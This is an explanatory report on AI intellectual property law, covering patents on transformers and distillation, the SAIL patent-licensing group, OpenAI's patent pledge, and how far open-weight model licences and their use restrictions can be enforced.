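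Google has also continued to obtain related patents, including one in February 2025 (listed in Trea's *Ashish Teku Vaswani*). Later applications in the same family let Google write new claims aimed at rivals' current products, as long as the original description supports them.

Suing over its transformer patent would be risky for Google. The defendant would probably challenge the patent as an abstract idea or as obvious given earlier work on attention, and a company such as Microsoft could countersue. The transformer has spread throughout the industry despite the patent. Google's main benefit so far may be that the patent discourages other companies from suing it.

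### Who holds the patents

The companies with the most patents do not necessarily have the best models. *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (Scherer, 2026) reports estimated figures for which patents held by members of the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL) would qualify for its shared licence. SAIL's members license patents on foundation models to one another. Foundation models are general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

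| Company | Share of its own patents that would qualify | Share of all members' qualifying patents |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 4.3% | 60.2% |
| Microsoft | 3.0% | 31.7% |
| Meta | 1.7% | At most 7.8% |
| Anthropic | 41.2% | 0.3% |

IBM had about 200 qualifying patents for every one of Anthropic's. Anthropic is a much younger company and can keep its methods secret, so this difference does not mean that it invented less.

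OpenAI also had a reputation for preferring secrecy, but The IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) counted eleven OpenAI patents and applications published by August 2024. OpenAI had asked for accelerated examination, which The IPKat took as a sign that the company might intend to enforce the patents.

China accounted for 74 per cent of the AI patents filed from 2010 to 2024, according to Stanford University figures that Scherer cites. Calvin and Leung warned against treating such totals as a measure of innovation. Chinese government incentives encouraged filing regardless of merit, and many Chinese patents were "utility models", which face less rigorous examination and last only ten years. Owners let 37 per cent of China's ordinary invention patents lapse early, compared with 15 per cent of patents in the United States.

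National totals also show little about DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, for which reliable counts are scarce, partly because recent applications may still be secret.

### OpenAI's pledge

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) dates OpenAI's promise about its patents to 11 October 2024. In the current version, OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025), the company pledges to "only use our patents defensively" on four conditions. The other party must not:

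- "threaten or assert a claim" against OpenAI;
- "initiate a proceeding" against it;
- "help someone else in such activities"; or
- "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

The last condition could remove most of the protection. A start-up that wins customers from OpenAI with a cheaper model arguably harms OpenAI, and the pledge does not exclude ordinary competition from what counts as harm. MBHB's *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024) similarly criticises the breadth of the exceptions.

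It is also unclear whether OpenAI could withdraw the pledge. The article *OpenAI's patent pledge* notes that the pledge has no clear time limits, which makes it hard for others to rely on. An American court might protect a company that had reasonably relied on the pledge, but the company would have to go to court to find out. In Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge*, Ghosh adds that the pledge leaves OpenAI free to enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and contracts.

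### Open research and lawsuits since 2020

Calvin and Leung described three possible futures for AI patents: open research would continue, lawsuits would lead to secrecy, or companies would pool their patents. They meant these as illustrations, not predictions, and parts of all three have happened.

In the scenario where open research continued, the threat of countersuits prevented a patent war, so companies kept publishing. As of late 2026, none of the leading model developers appears to have sued another over AI patents, but only some have remained open. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish weights and detailed reports, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret.

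The lawsuits have come mainly from outsiders. A company that sells no AI products has little to fear from a countersuit, so a large defensive portfolio does not deter it. Calvin and Leung recognised this danger, and several cases fit their description:

- Singular Computing, founded by the computer scientist Joseph Bates, sued Google over the chips that run its AI services. Robson (2024), in *Google faces $7bn US patent lawsuit over AI tech*, reported that it sought up to $7 billion. The two sides settled that month on undisclosed terms, according to the Iranian news agency Mehr.
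- Neural AI sued NVIDIA in 2024 over ways of speeding up neural networks. Mondaq's *NVIDIA AI Chips Targeted In New West Texas Complaint* explains that its patents came from another company, Neurala, in the month Neural AI was created.
- The University of Tennessee Research Foundation, which licenses the university's inventions, sued Anthropic in July 2026. Brittain, in *Anthropic sued for infringing neural network technology patents*, describes this as probably the first patent case against the company.
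- Flinn Artificial Intelligence Technologies sued both Anthropic and OpenAI on 12 November 2026 over five patents, according to Reuters' *Anthropic et OpenAI poursuivis en justice pour violation présumée des brevets d'inventeurs*.

Weld (2026) reports in *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* that the Flinn patents cover AI attention. Flinn says its inventors filed machine learning patents in 2015 and 2016, before Google applied for its transformer patent. Developers could therefore face claims over attention even if Google never sues them.

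Companies sometimes buy patents before a hostile buyer can. Allied Security Trust (2026), whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, completed 47 purchases and licences through its 2025 programme for $5.1 million, an average of about $109,000 each. AI is one of its priorities for 2026.

The secrecy around leading models came before these lawsuits, so the lawsuits probably did not cause it. A developer that sells access to a model has a commercial reason to hide its methods even if nobody threatens to sue. Lawsuits may still make developers more careful about what they publish, since AIIA used MVision's blog post as evidence against it.

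### A shared licence for foundation models

Calvin and Leung's patent-pool scenario has become more realistic since Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft founded SAIL, a patent licensing group, in April 2026. ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group* found no earlier collective licence for AI patents. According to Legal 500's *Beyond Defensive IP* (2026), SAIL had 11 members by 23 November, after Canon and Fujitsu joined. Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and xAI were not members.

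Members pay $25,000 a year and no royalties. Each member licenses the others to use its patents for foundation models and for software that trains, tests, connects or controls them. The licence excludes hardware, user interfaces and applications for particular industries.

Members of the Shared AI License Foundation had filed or acquired more than 33,000 patent families (groups of patents and applications for the same invention) since 2019, according to the foundation's launch statement (2026). This figure appears to count all the members' inventions, not just those in AI, so the shared licence covers far fewer.

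Mondaq's *SAIL Membership Agreement Explained* describes how the agreement discourages lawsuits. A member that sues another over covered technology can lose its licence to that company's patents if it doesn't resolve the matter within 30 days of receiving notice. The licences it has granted are permanent and bind anyone who later buys its patents, so a member in financial trouble could sell its patents, but the buyer could not use them to sue the other members over foundation models.

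Calvin and Leung hoped that a pool might also promote ethical standards, for example by refusing licences to makers of autonomous weapons. SAIL does not seem designed for this. Mondaq's list of grounds for suspending or ending membership includes lawsuits, unpaid fees and American export controls, but not harmful uses of AI.

SAIL makes it safer for members to use techniques they already know about, but it doesn't require them to share weights, data or trade secrets. It also offers little certainty to people who download a member's model. If Meta published a model that used an IBM patent, Meta would have a licence, but a non-member running the model would not automatically have one. That user might argue that Meta's authorised release had used up IBM's rights, as an authorised sale can. That argument may not work for a free download, especially since the user's computer makes new copies of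 the weights.

### Government secrecy orders

Governments can also prevent publication. Under section 181 of the United States Patent Act, the Patent Office lets defence agencies examine applications that might affect national security. If an agency decides disclosure would be harmful, the office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year in peacetime, but the office can renew it repeatedly. An applicant who knowingly breaks the order can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. Applicants can also claim compensation.

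Calvin and Leung report that US secrecy orders covered 5,792 patent applications in 2018, the most since the Cold War. Britain can issue similar orders, and China requires a security review before anyone seeks a foreign patent on an invention made there.

The Patent Office has used these orders on mathematical techniques. In 1978, it imposed one on an encryption method invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but withdrew it after he and his university protested. No order on a training method for a large AI model appears to be publicly known, though an applicant under an order usually cannot discuss the invention.

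Suppose an American laboratory applied for a patent on a training method that made models much better at finding security flaws in software. A secrecy order would stop the laboratory from describing the method in a technical report or applying for patents abroad. The laboratory could probably keep using the method internally, because the order restricts disclosure.

The laboratory might even be able to publish the resulting weights, provided they did not reveal the method and no other law, such as export controls, prevented publication. The model's ability to find security flaws would then spread while the training method remained secret. An order covering the architecture would be a greater obstacle to release, because users need to know the architecture to run the weights.

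Secrecy orders under section 181 apply only to inventions in patent applications, so they do not cover methods that laboratories keep as trade secrets. An order would also conceal little about a method that a laboratory has already published. If the government began to use these orders widely for AI, developers would have another reason not to apply for patents.

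## What release licences grant and whether their limits can be enforced

Developers usually publish weights under a licence, and most of these licences allow almost any use. Others restrict what people may do with the model or which companies may host it. Developers may struggle to enforce those restrictions, especially if copyright doesn't cover the weights. As of late 2026, no developer appears to have sued anyone for breaking an open-weight licence.

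### How common each kind of licence is

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 models that people had downloaded most from Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

| Terms | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence | 307 | 61.4% |
| Custom licence that includes a use policy | 89 | 17.8% |
| Google's Gemma terms, with a separate use policy | 17 | 3.4% |
| Other partly restrictive licence | 12 | 2.4% |
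| No explicit licence | 75 | 15.0% |

Of the 307 models with permissive licences, 223 used Apache 2.0 and 63 used MIT. The survey counted each model once regardless of its abilities, so a small model for sorting text counted as much as a frontier model.

If copyright covers weights, nobody has express permission to copy the 75 models without a licence. When a developer has published a model, a court would probably infer permission to download and run it, but might not infer permission to sell access to it.

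Some developers also publish use policies that conflict with their licences. Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2 per cent of the sample, mostly used Apache 2.0. Alibaba has a usage policy for them but doesn't mention it in the licences or the model cards. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for such restrictions, because it gives recipients broad rights and sets out all the conditions for passing the work on.

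### The terms of six licences

The table compares five widely used kinds of licence with the one Moonshot AI wrote for Kimi K3.

| Licence | Rights granted | Main limits | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Broad permission, with no mention of patents | Keep the notices | No termination clause |
| Apache 2.0 | Copyright and patents | Keep the notices and mark changed files | A patent lawsuit over the work ends the patent licence only |
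| Llama 4 | All Meta's rights in the model | Use policy, label, and a limit on very large companies | Termination by Meta for breach, or an intellectual property lawsuit over the model |
| OpenRAIL (Stable Diffusion 2) | Copyright and patents | List of forbidden uses | A patent lawsuit over the model ends the patent licence only |
| OpenMDW 1.1 | Copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights | Keep the licence and notices | A patent or copyright lawsuit over the model |
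| Kimi K3 | Broad permission, with no mention of patents | Separate agreement for large hosting businesses, and a label for large products | No termination clause |

The MIT licence does not mention patents, but an American court would probably stop DeepSeek from suing recipients over a patent they could not avoid infringing when they ran its model, because someone who permits an act normally can't sue over it afterwards.

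Apache 2.0 includes an express patent licence from each contributor, covering the patent claims that its contribution necessarily infringes, alone or in combination with the rest of the work. This should cover a patent on the architecture, since nobody can run the model without using the architecture. It probably doesn't cover a patent on the training method, because running the weights does not carry out that method. A developer could therefore publish its weights under Apache 2.0 and still sue a rival that used the patented method to train another model. The licence also gives no rights under other companies' patents, such as Google's on the transformer.

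Apache 2.0 applies to a "work of authorship", so if weights have no author, the licence, read literally, might not cover them, and recipients would lose the patent licence too. A court would probably not let a developer avoid its own promise this way. OpenMDW removes the doubt by expressly covering a model's architecture and parameters.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) has more restrictions. A company needs Meta's permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 4 came out, but not if it passes that number later. Anyone who distributes the model, or offers a product that contains it, must display "Built with Llama". Users must also follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which forbids uses such as generating fake reviews. Meta can end the licence for any breach, and the recipient must then delete the model. *Llama 3 versus LLama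 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) shows that the Llama 3.1 licence dropped an earlier ban on using Llama to improve other companies' language models.

OpenRAIL licences combine a grant much like Apache 2.0's with a list of forbidden uses. Henderson and Lemley quote several from the licence for Stable Diffusion 2, including harassing people and spreading verifiably false information to harm others. Anyone who passes on the model or a fine-tuned version must impose the same restrictions on the recipient. The developer also reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely, but it cannot do this with downloaded copies.

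### The dispute over OpenMDW

OpenMDW 1.1 came out in May 2026. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), a request for the Open Source Initiative to approve the licence, reports that NVIDIA had adopted it for 19 models by August. Under version 1.0, recipients lost their rights if they sued anyone alleging that the model infringed a patent. The only substantive change in version 1.1 is that this also applies to copyright lawsuits, unless the recipient is responding to a similar lawsuit against it.

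Under OpenMDW 1.1, a novelist who sues a developer because its model has memorised her book loses her licence to use the model. Under Apache 2.0 she would keep it. Pamela Chestek, a lawyer who took part in the review, objected to this clause because copyright infringement, unlike patent infringement, always involves copying. In her view, the clause makes an innocent author give up her licence for responding to what may have been a deliberate wrong.

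Dolan replied that the author could still win damages and an order against distribution. He saw little reason for her to keep using a model she had told a court was unlawful. He compared the clause's target to SCO, a company that claimed Linux infringed its rights while still distributing it.

Dolan's reply does not consider that the novelist might want to keep using the model to collect evidence of what it has memorised. If she loses the licence and copyright covers the weights, she might have to rely on fair use or ask the court to order access. If no right covers them, losing the licence does not stop her from using the model. As of late 2026, the Open Source Initiative does not appear to have decided whether to approve OpenMDW.

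### Moonshot AI's terms for Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's earlier Kimi K2 had a "modified MIT" licence. As Willison explains, it added only a duty to display the model's name in products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The Kimi K3 licence keeps this duty and also restricts what it calls "Model as a Service" businesses, which give other people access to a language model and meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data.

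A company in that business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI if it and its affiliates have taken more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 consecutive months. Revenue from every source counts, so a company that earns $3 million from hosting models would exceed the limit if its parent earned $18 million from selling furniture. Without an agreement, the company may not use Kimi K3 for any commercial purpose that involves third parties. Internal use is exempt, so a bank of any size can run the model for its own staff.

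### Conditions and promises

Even if copyright covers weights, breaking a licence does not always infringe that copyright. American courts distinguish between conditions, which limit the permission to copy, and covenants, which are promises the recipient makes. Copying a work without meeting a condition is unlicensed and can infringe copyright, whereas breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract.

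The leading case on open licences is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), about software for controlling model railways. Robert Jacobsen released the software under the Artistic License, which let people modify and distribute it if they identified their changes and kept the licence information. Katzer did neither. Stanford CIS (2008) explains that the trial court saw at most a breach of contract, partly because the licence was so broad. The Federal Circuit disagreed and sent the case back. The legal blog Filewrapper notes that the licence granted its rights "provided that" users met its terms, a phrase that creates a condition under California law.

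In *MDY Industries, LLC v. Blizzard Entertainment, Inc.* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US states, considered Glider, a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically. MDY sold Glider, and Blizzard's terms forbade such programs. According to Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions versus Contract Covenants* (2011), the court held that a licensee infringes copyright only by exceeding the licence in a way that involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. Using Glider did not alter or copy the game, so players who used it breached their contract but did not infringe copyright. The court worried that a software company could otherwise turn any behaviour it disliked into infringement.

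The notice requirements in MIT and Apache 2.0 are probably conditions, because they apply when people distribute copies. Kimi K3's restriction on hosting also has a good chance of being a condition, because its licence grants permission "subject to the following conditions" and hosting the model requires copying it. The duty to display the name is less certain to be one, since a hosted service may never give its customers a copy of the weights.

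Bans on particular uses are the hardest to treat as conditions, because a computer copies the weights into memory in the same way whether the user wants an honest review or a fake one. In *MDY*, Blizzard's players also copied the game into memory, but the court did not treat the ban on bots as a condition. A developer could write a licence that permits copying only for approved purposes, but a court that followed *MDY* might still ask how the ban related to copying.

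Meta can get around this problem by ending the licence. If it does so because someone generated fake reviews, that person no longer has permission to copy the weights and may infringe copyright each time a computer loads them. The OpenRAIL licence for Stable Diffusion 2 has no comparable clause.

### Who has accepted the terms

A developer without a copyright has to show that the recipient agreed to a contract. Meta's licence applies to anyone who clicks "I Accept" or who uses or distributes the model. Clicking is good evidence of agreement, but use alone is much weaker evidence.

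American courts are reluctant to enforce terms that a website only links to. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people downloaded a free program by clicking a button, and the licence terms were further down the page. The court held that they had not agreed to terms they had no reason to notice. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), even a link close to the checkout button was not enough. Chae and colleagues therefore doubt that a use policy binds downloaders if the model card doesn't mention it. Permissive licences avoid most of this problem because they mainly give permission, which recipients don't have to agree to.

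OpenMDW treats anyone who exercises the rights it grants as having accepted its terms. But if no intellectual property right covers the weights, a recipient could argue that the law already allowed what it did.

Henderson and Lemley also ask what a developer gives in return for the recipient's promises if it has no rights to license. The best reply is that the developer gives access to a file it could have kept secret. That reply works for people who download the model from the developer, but not for someone who gets the weights from a stranger and never sees the terms.

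Developers try to bind later recipients by requiring each recipient to pass the licence terms on. If somebody in a chain of downloads leaves the terms out, the developer can sue that person for breach of contract but generally can't hold the next recipient to the missing terms. Companies that host models also set terms for their customers. Databricks' *Terms of Use Kimi Moonshot Models*, for example, let the company cut off customers it reasonably suspects of breaking its terms. Databricks can enforce this itself because it controls the servers.

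### When copyright law overrides a contract

Someone who accepted the licence terms may still have a defence. Section 301 of the Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, a rule known as pre-emption. Contract law is state law, and the federal appeals courts disagree about how pre-emption applies to contract claims.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a customer bought a database of telephone listings on disc and put the listings online, although the licence forbade commercial use. The court assumed that copyright did not protect the listings but enforced the licence anyway. It reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who agree to it.

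A court in New York took a different view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics but did not own the copyright in them, said Google had breached Genius's terms of use by copying its transcriptions. The court held that this contract claim was in substance a copyright claim, so section 301 overrode it. Henderson and Lemley think recent decisions on pre-emption may weaken developers' contract claims further.

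The terms most likely to support a copyright claim are also the most vulnerable to pre-emption. Moonshot AI's restriction on hosting is closely connected to copying, which helps a copyright claim if copyright covers the weights. If it doesn't, a court could find the restriction pre-empted as an attempt to create a copyright by contract. A ban on fake reviews has little to do with copying, so breaking it is unlikely to infringe copyright, but a contract claim is more likely to survive pre-emption. Henderson and Lemley similarly expect responsible-use terms to fare better than terms that restrict competition, which may also conflict with antitrust law.

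Developers could also argue that section 301 doesn't apply to weights, because it covers only works within the subject matter of copyright, and a file with no human author may fall outside that subject matter. The lack of a human author, which defeats the copyright claim, would then help the developer enforce the contract. A court could still refuse to enforce the contract if it thought the terms interfered with the aims of federal copyright law.

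European law is more favourable to contracts that restrict the use of unprotected material. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Database Directive does not stop the owner of a database from restricting its use by contract when neither copyright nor the database right protects it. The owner must still show that the user agreed to the contract, and national law may impose other limits.

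Two other American statutes are unlikely to help developers much. One forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, but published weights normally have no lock. The other, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, deals with unauthorised access to computers, but people who download a model run it on machines they are entitled to use.

### A company that generates fake reviews

Suppose a marketing company in California accepts Meta's licence, downloads Llama 4 and uses it to write fake product reviews. It earns $150,000 before Meta finds out and ends the licence. The company ignores Meta's notice and earns another $50,000.

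If copyright covers the weights, Meta probably has only a contract claim over the first $150,000 under *MDY*. Once the licence has ended, Meta can also sue for copyright infringement. It could ask the court to stop the company from using the model and award any later profits that came from that use. It could instead ask for statutory damages, which normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work and can reach $150,000 for wilful infringement. To qualify for statutory damages, Meta must generally have registered its copyright before the infringement began.

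If copyright doesn't cover the weights and Meta has no patent, it can rely only on the contract. Contract damages compensate for loss, and Meta would struggle to prove any, since it gave the model away. It could ask the court to enforce the duty to delete the model. But that duty resembles a copyright owner's control over copies, so the licensee would have a stronger pre-emption defence against it than against the ban on fake reviews.

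Suppose Meta also holds a valid American patent on Llama 4's architecture. Meta's licence covers all its rights in the model, so the company is licensed under the patent too, but only until the licence ends. After that, running the model infringes the patent whether or not copyright covers the weights. Meta would be entitled to at least a reasonable royalty. If a court set the royalty at 2 per cent of the later revenue, Meta would get $1,000, far less than the cost of the lawsuit. An order to stop using the model would be worth more, but American courts don't grant one automatically.

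Patents also suit use restrictions better than copyright does, because they give their owners an exclusive right over use. In *General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric* (1938), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer licensed to make amplifiers for home use infringed the patents by knowingly selling them for use in cinemas. A developer could license its patent only for approved uses, and anyone who used the model for something else might infringe from the first such use. The licence would have to limit the patent rights it grants, since a separate promise to follow a use policy might not be enough.

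The outcome could be very different if the company had got the weights from an unofficial copy and never accepted Meta's terms:

| Meta's rights | Company accepted the licence | Company never accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the weights | Contract claim, plus a copyright claim after termination | Copyright claim from the first copy |
| Neither copyright nor a patent | Contract claim only | Probably no claim |
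| Patent on the architecture, but no copyright | Contract claim, plus a patent claim after termination | Patent claim from the first run |

The company could defend itself by relying on Meta's public licence, but it would then have to accept the licence's restrictions.

### Meta's takedown notices and later disputes

Meta announced the first LLaMA model in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. Within about a week, someone had posted a download link on the message board 4chan, so people who had never accepted Meta's terms could get the weights. One of Meta's takedown notices led GitHub to remove a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere.

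When a site removes material under the American takedown procedure, the person who posted it can send a counter-notice. The site normally restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. Meta therefore had to choose between suing and letting contested copies return. It did not sue, and in July it published Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

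When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, no developer had asked a court for damages or an order to enforce its model terms. They suggest that sexual images of real people made without consent would be a good test case, because licences for image models almost always forbid them. The San Francisco City Attorney sued websites over such images that year, but the models' developers did not.

A dispute over Kimi K2.5 in March 2026 also stayed out of court. The model's licence had the same display rule as Kimi K2's (Willison, 2026). The coding company Cursor launched its Composer 2 model without mentioning Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users found references to Kimi and pressed Cursor for an explanation. Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5 but said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing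 used to make Composer 2.

Moonshot AI did not accuse Cursor of breaking the licence. In a statement that Willison quotes, it congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to the model through an authorised commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI. Such an agreement can replace the terms of the public licence, so the episode does not show whether Moonshot AI could have enforced the display rule. Users may still notice which model a product is based on, as they did here, even when the product's developer does not disclose it.

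Legislators can also make licence terms enforceable where copyright might not. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain large providers to build hidden labels into AI-generated content and to make licensees keep the labelling feature. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled it, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. The licensee's duty comes from the statute, so it doesn't depend on whether copyright covers the weights. A provider that released its model under Apache 2.0 would have trouble complying, because it has already promised recipients an irrevocable copyright licence.

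## Building a new model from a released one

A developer can build a new model from a released one by fine-tuning it, which keeps most of the original weights, or by distilling it, which trains a different model on its outputs. If copyright covers weights, it probably also covers most fine-tuned versions, but it gives the original developer almost no claim over a distilled model. The main legal limits on distillation are contracts and a family of Google patents that covers some versions of the technique.

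### What fine-tuning keeps

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but it usually makes small updates using far less data than the original training, so nearly all the weights stay close to their previous values.

A cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on known as an adapter. For a grid of weights $W$, the model then uses

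$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is a tall, narrow grid and $A$ a short, wide one. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With $B$ only 16 columns wide and $A$ 16 rows high, the adapter holds 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many. The developer can publish the adapter alone, or add $BA$ to $W$ and publish the merged weights.

Some developers have published only the differences between the old and new weights. The first LLaMA licence did not let researchers pass on Meta's weights, so in 2023 the team behind Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned from LLaMA, released only the differences. Users had to get the original weights elsewhere and add the differences to them.

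### When a fine-tuned model is a derivative work

Under US law, a copyright owner controls the right to copy a work and the right to make derivative works, which are new works based on it, such as translations. If a court held that copyright covers Llama 4's weights, making a fully fine-tuned version would almost certainly require Meta's permission, whether the court called the result a copy or a derivative work. Slightly changing every weight would not remove that requirement, just as slightly changing the colour of every pixel doesn't make a photograph new.

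The answer is less obvious after a lot of further training. Cursor said that Kimi K2.5 accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to train Composer 2, but that would not settle the question. A court would ask how much of the original weights remained, and a long reinforcement-learning run can leave most of them nearly unchanged.

An adapter published separately is a harder case because it contains none of the original weights. Two Ninth Circuit decisions about video games support different answers. *Galoob v. Nintendo* (1992) concerned a device that altered games during play, for example by giving a character extra lives. The court held that the device did not create a derivative work because it neither contained the game nor produced a lasting version of it. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), a company sold new levels that players had made for Duke Nukem 3D. The files contained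 no artwork, only instructions for arranging the game's own pictures, but the court found that they probably infringed because the levels were in effect sequels to the game's story.

The adapter seems closer to the device in *Galoob*. Unlike the device's effects, the adapter is permanent, but it doesn't continue a story, because weights don't contain one. Apache 2.0's definition of derivative works also excludes works that "remain separable" from the original. The base model's developer would still keep some control, because people who train or use the adapter have to copy the base weights. A fine-tuner who published the merged file would be in the same position as anyone else who distributes the base weights.

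### How a student learns from a teacher

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google set out the standard method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A model gives each possible answer $i$ a score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value evens out the probabilities. Suppose a teacher model scores a picture of a cat 6 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "car". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002. At 3, they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The student can learn much more clearly from the second set that a cat resembles a dog more than a car, which it could not learn from the correct label alone.

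Training then adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i(\theta)$$

where $p_i$ are the teacher's probabilities and $q_i$ the student's, both at the raised temperature. The loss is lowest when they agree. A small student usually can't match its teacher exactly, so the paper recommends a small extra term that rewards the correct answer.

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on speech recognition. A single model with about 85 million weights classified 58.9 per cent of short slices of speech correctly, and ten such models combined reached 61.1 per cent. One model distilled from the ten reached 60.8 per cent.

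A developer that has only the teacher's text can train the student to predict that text word by word, like any other training data. This works better when the teacher writes out its reasoning steps. eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained* calls such reasoning much richer training material than a final answer, although it may not reflect what the model computed.

DeepSeek's R1 shows how much ability can pass this way from an openly released teacher. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence and expressly allowed distillation. It also used about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. These are their scores on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition:

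| Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8% |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Qwen trained by reinforcement learning, with no teacher | 32 billion | 47.0% |

Of the two 32-billion-weight models, the one with a teacher did much better than the one that had to find its own solutions. Newer models score far higher, but the comparison is still informative.

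Distillation makes most sense when somebody else has already trained the teacher. Ramapuram, Littwin and Webb found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that distilling from an existing teacher beats ordinary training up to an amount of computing that grows predictably with the student's size. If a developer has to train a teacher for only one student, ordinary training is generally better. An open-weight release spares everyone the cost of training a teacher, and free tools handle much of the remaining work. Patiño, Rasul and colleagues (2026) describe one such tool, built for teachers with more than 100 billion weights, in *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL*.

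### Copyright in the teacher and in its answers

Even if copyright covered the teacher's weights, a claim that the student copied them would fail, because the student's weights come from its own training. DeepSeek's students did contain copied weights, but these came from Qwen and Llama, the models DeepSeek started from, and not from the teacher, R1. The Llama student was still subject to Meta's licence.

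The developer of a released teacher model has one better argument, which is that running the teacher to collect its answers copies its weights into memory. A distiller without permission might owe damages for that copying, but the student model would still not be a copy of the teacher.

The distiller keeps the original model's answers and trains on them. In the United States these answers usually have no human author, so nobody owns the copyright in them, except perhaps in passages that a user wrote or substantially edited. Henderson and Lemley point out that several AI companies disclaim ownership of their models' output, or assign it to the user, while forbidding the user to compete with the company. A company that has assigned its rights to the user can hardly sue for copyright infringement over the same text.

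British law might protect some answers as computer-generated works, but a court would then have to decide whether the developer or the user had made the arrangements necessary to create them. The Beijing Internet Court's decision on AI pictures favours the user, who in distillation is the distiller. In all these countries, an answer that reproduces a memorised novel remains subject to the novelist's rights, and a laboratory that copies the answer into a training set may infringe them.

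The teacher model's developer could also have a claim under Chinese unfair-competition law. But the ethical rule in *Douyin v. Yiruike* prohibited taking a trained model's structure and parameters. Distillation takes neither, so a court would have to extend the rule to cover it.

### Google's distillation patents

Google applied for a patent on distillation in June 2014, nine months before its researchers published their paper. It now has at least four American patents in that patent family, and their claims differ in important ways.

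| Patent or application | What the student must match | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 11,423,337, granted August 2022 | The teacher's score for each class | The teacher's must be above 1 |
| 11,900,232, granted February 2024 | The teacher's distribution of scores | The student's must change after training |
| Application published May 2026 | The teacher's "target output" | The teacher must have a temperature setting |

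The patent *Training distilled machine learning models* (2024) should be in force, because its first renewal fee is not due until August 2027. The patents in its family should generally last until June 2035 if Google keeps paying the renewal fees.

For a language model, the "classes" would be the tokens in its vocabulary. A developer in the United States that downloads a teacher and trains a student on the teacher's softened probabilities, as in the cat example, probably infringes Google's 2022 patent, *Training distilled machine learning models*. Many developers now leave the temperature at 1. The formula DeepSeek used to merge its specialists has no temperature, so distillation with that formula would fall outside the 2022 patent's claim.

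The 2024 claim is trickier because it covers a student model whose temperature differs between training and use, and people commonly run language models at about 0.7 to make their answers more predictable. Google could argue that training at 1 and running at 0.7 is enough to infringe. The developer could reply that its training code had no temperature setting at all, or that its customers chose the temperature used after training. Both arguments seem reasonable, and no court appears to have considered them.

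Training on text alone is outside both claims, because the student learns from the words the teacher produced, not from its distribution of scores. The newest application, *Training Distilled Machine Learning Models* (Vinyals, Dean and Hinton, 2026), could change this. Its main claim, as published, requires only a teacher with a temperature setting and a loss that measures the gap between the two models' outputs, and Google might argue that text counts as an output. Such a broad claim would be hard to defend, because in 2000 other researchers had already described training one network to imitate several.

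Google's patents could also affect people who distribute distillation software, because the patents claim storage media containing instructions for the method as well as the method itself. Distillation programs commonly let users adjust the temperature.

Google obtained a European patent on its original application but failed with a later one. In the European Patent Office's *T 1425/21* (2024), a board of appeal accepted that a smaller student model needs less memory, but said this was not a technical effect unless the student also performed well enough. Google argued that its claim covered only students that matched their teacher models. The board read "matches" as the aim of the training, not a guaranteed result, and noted that the application gave no results for any pair of models. Just Patent Law's *T 1425/21* (2025) questions the board's reasoning with an example from chemistry, asking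 whether a reactor's higher output would stop being a technical effect if the reactor cost more. The comparison is fair, although Google could have strengthened its case by including test results.

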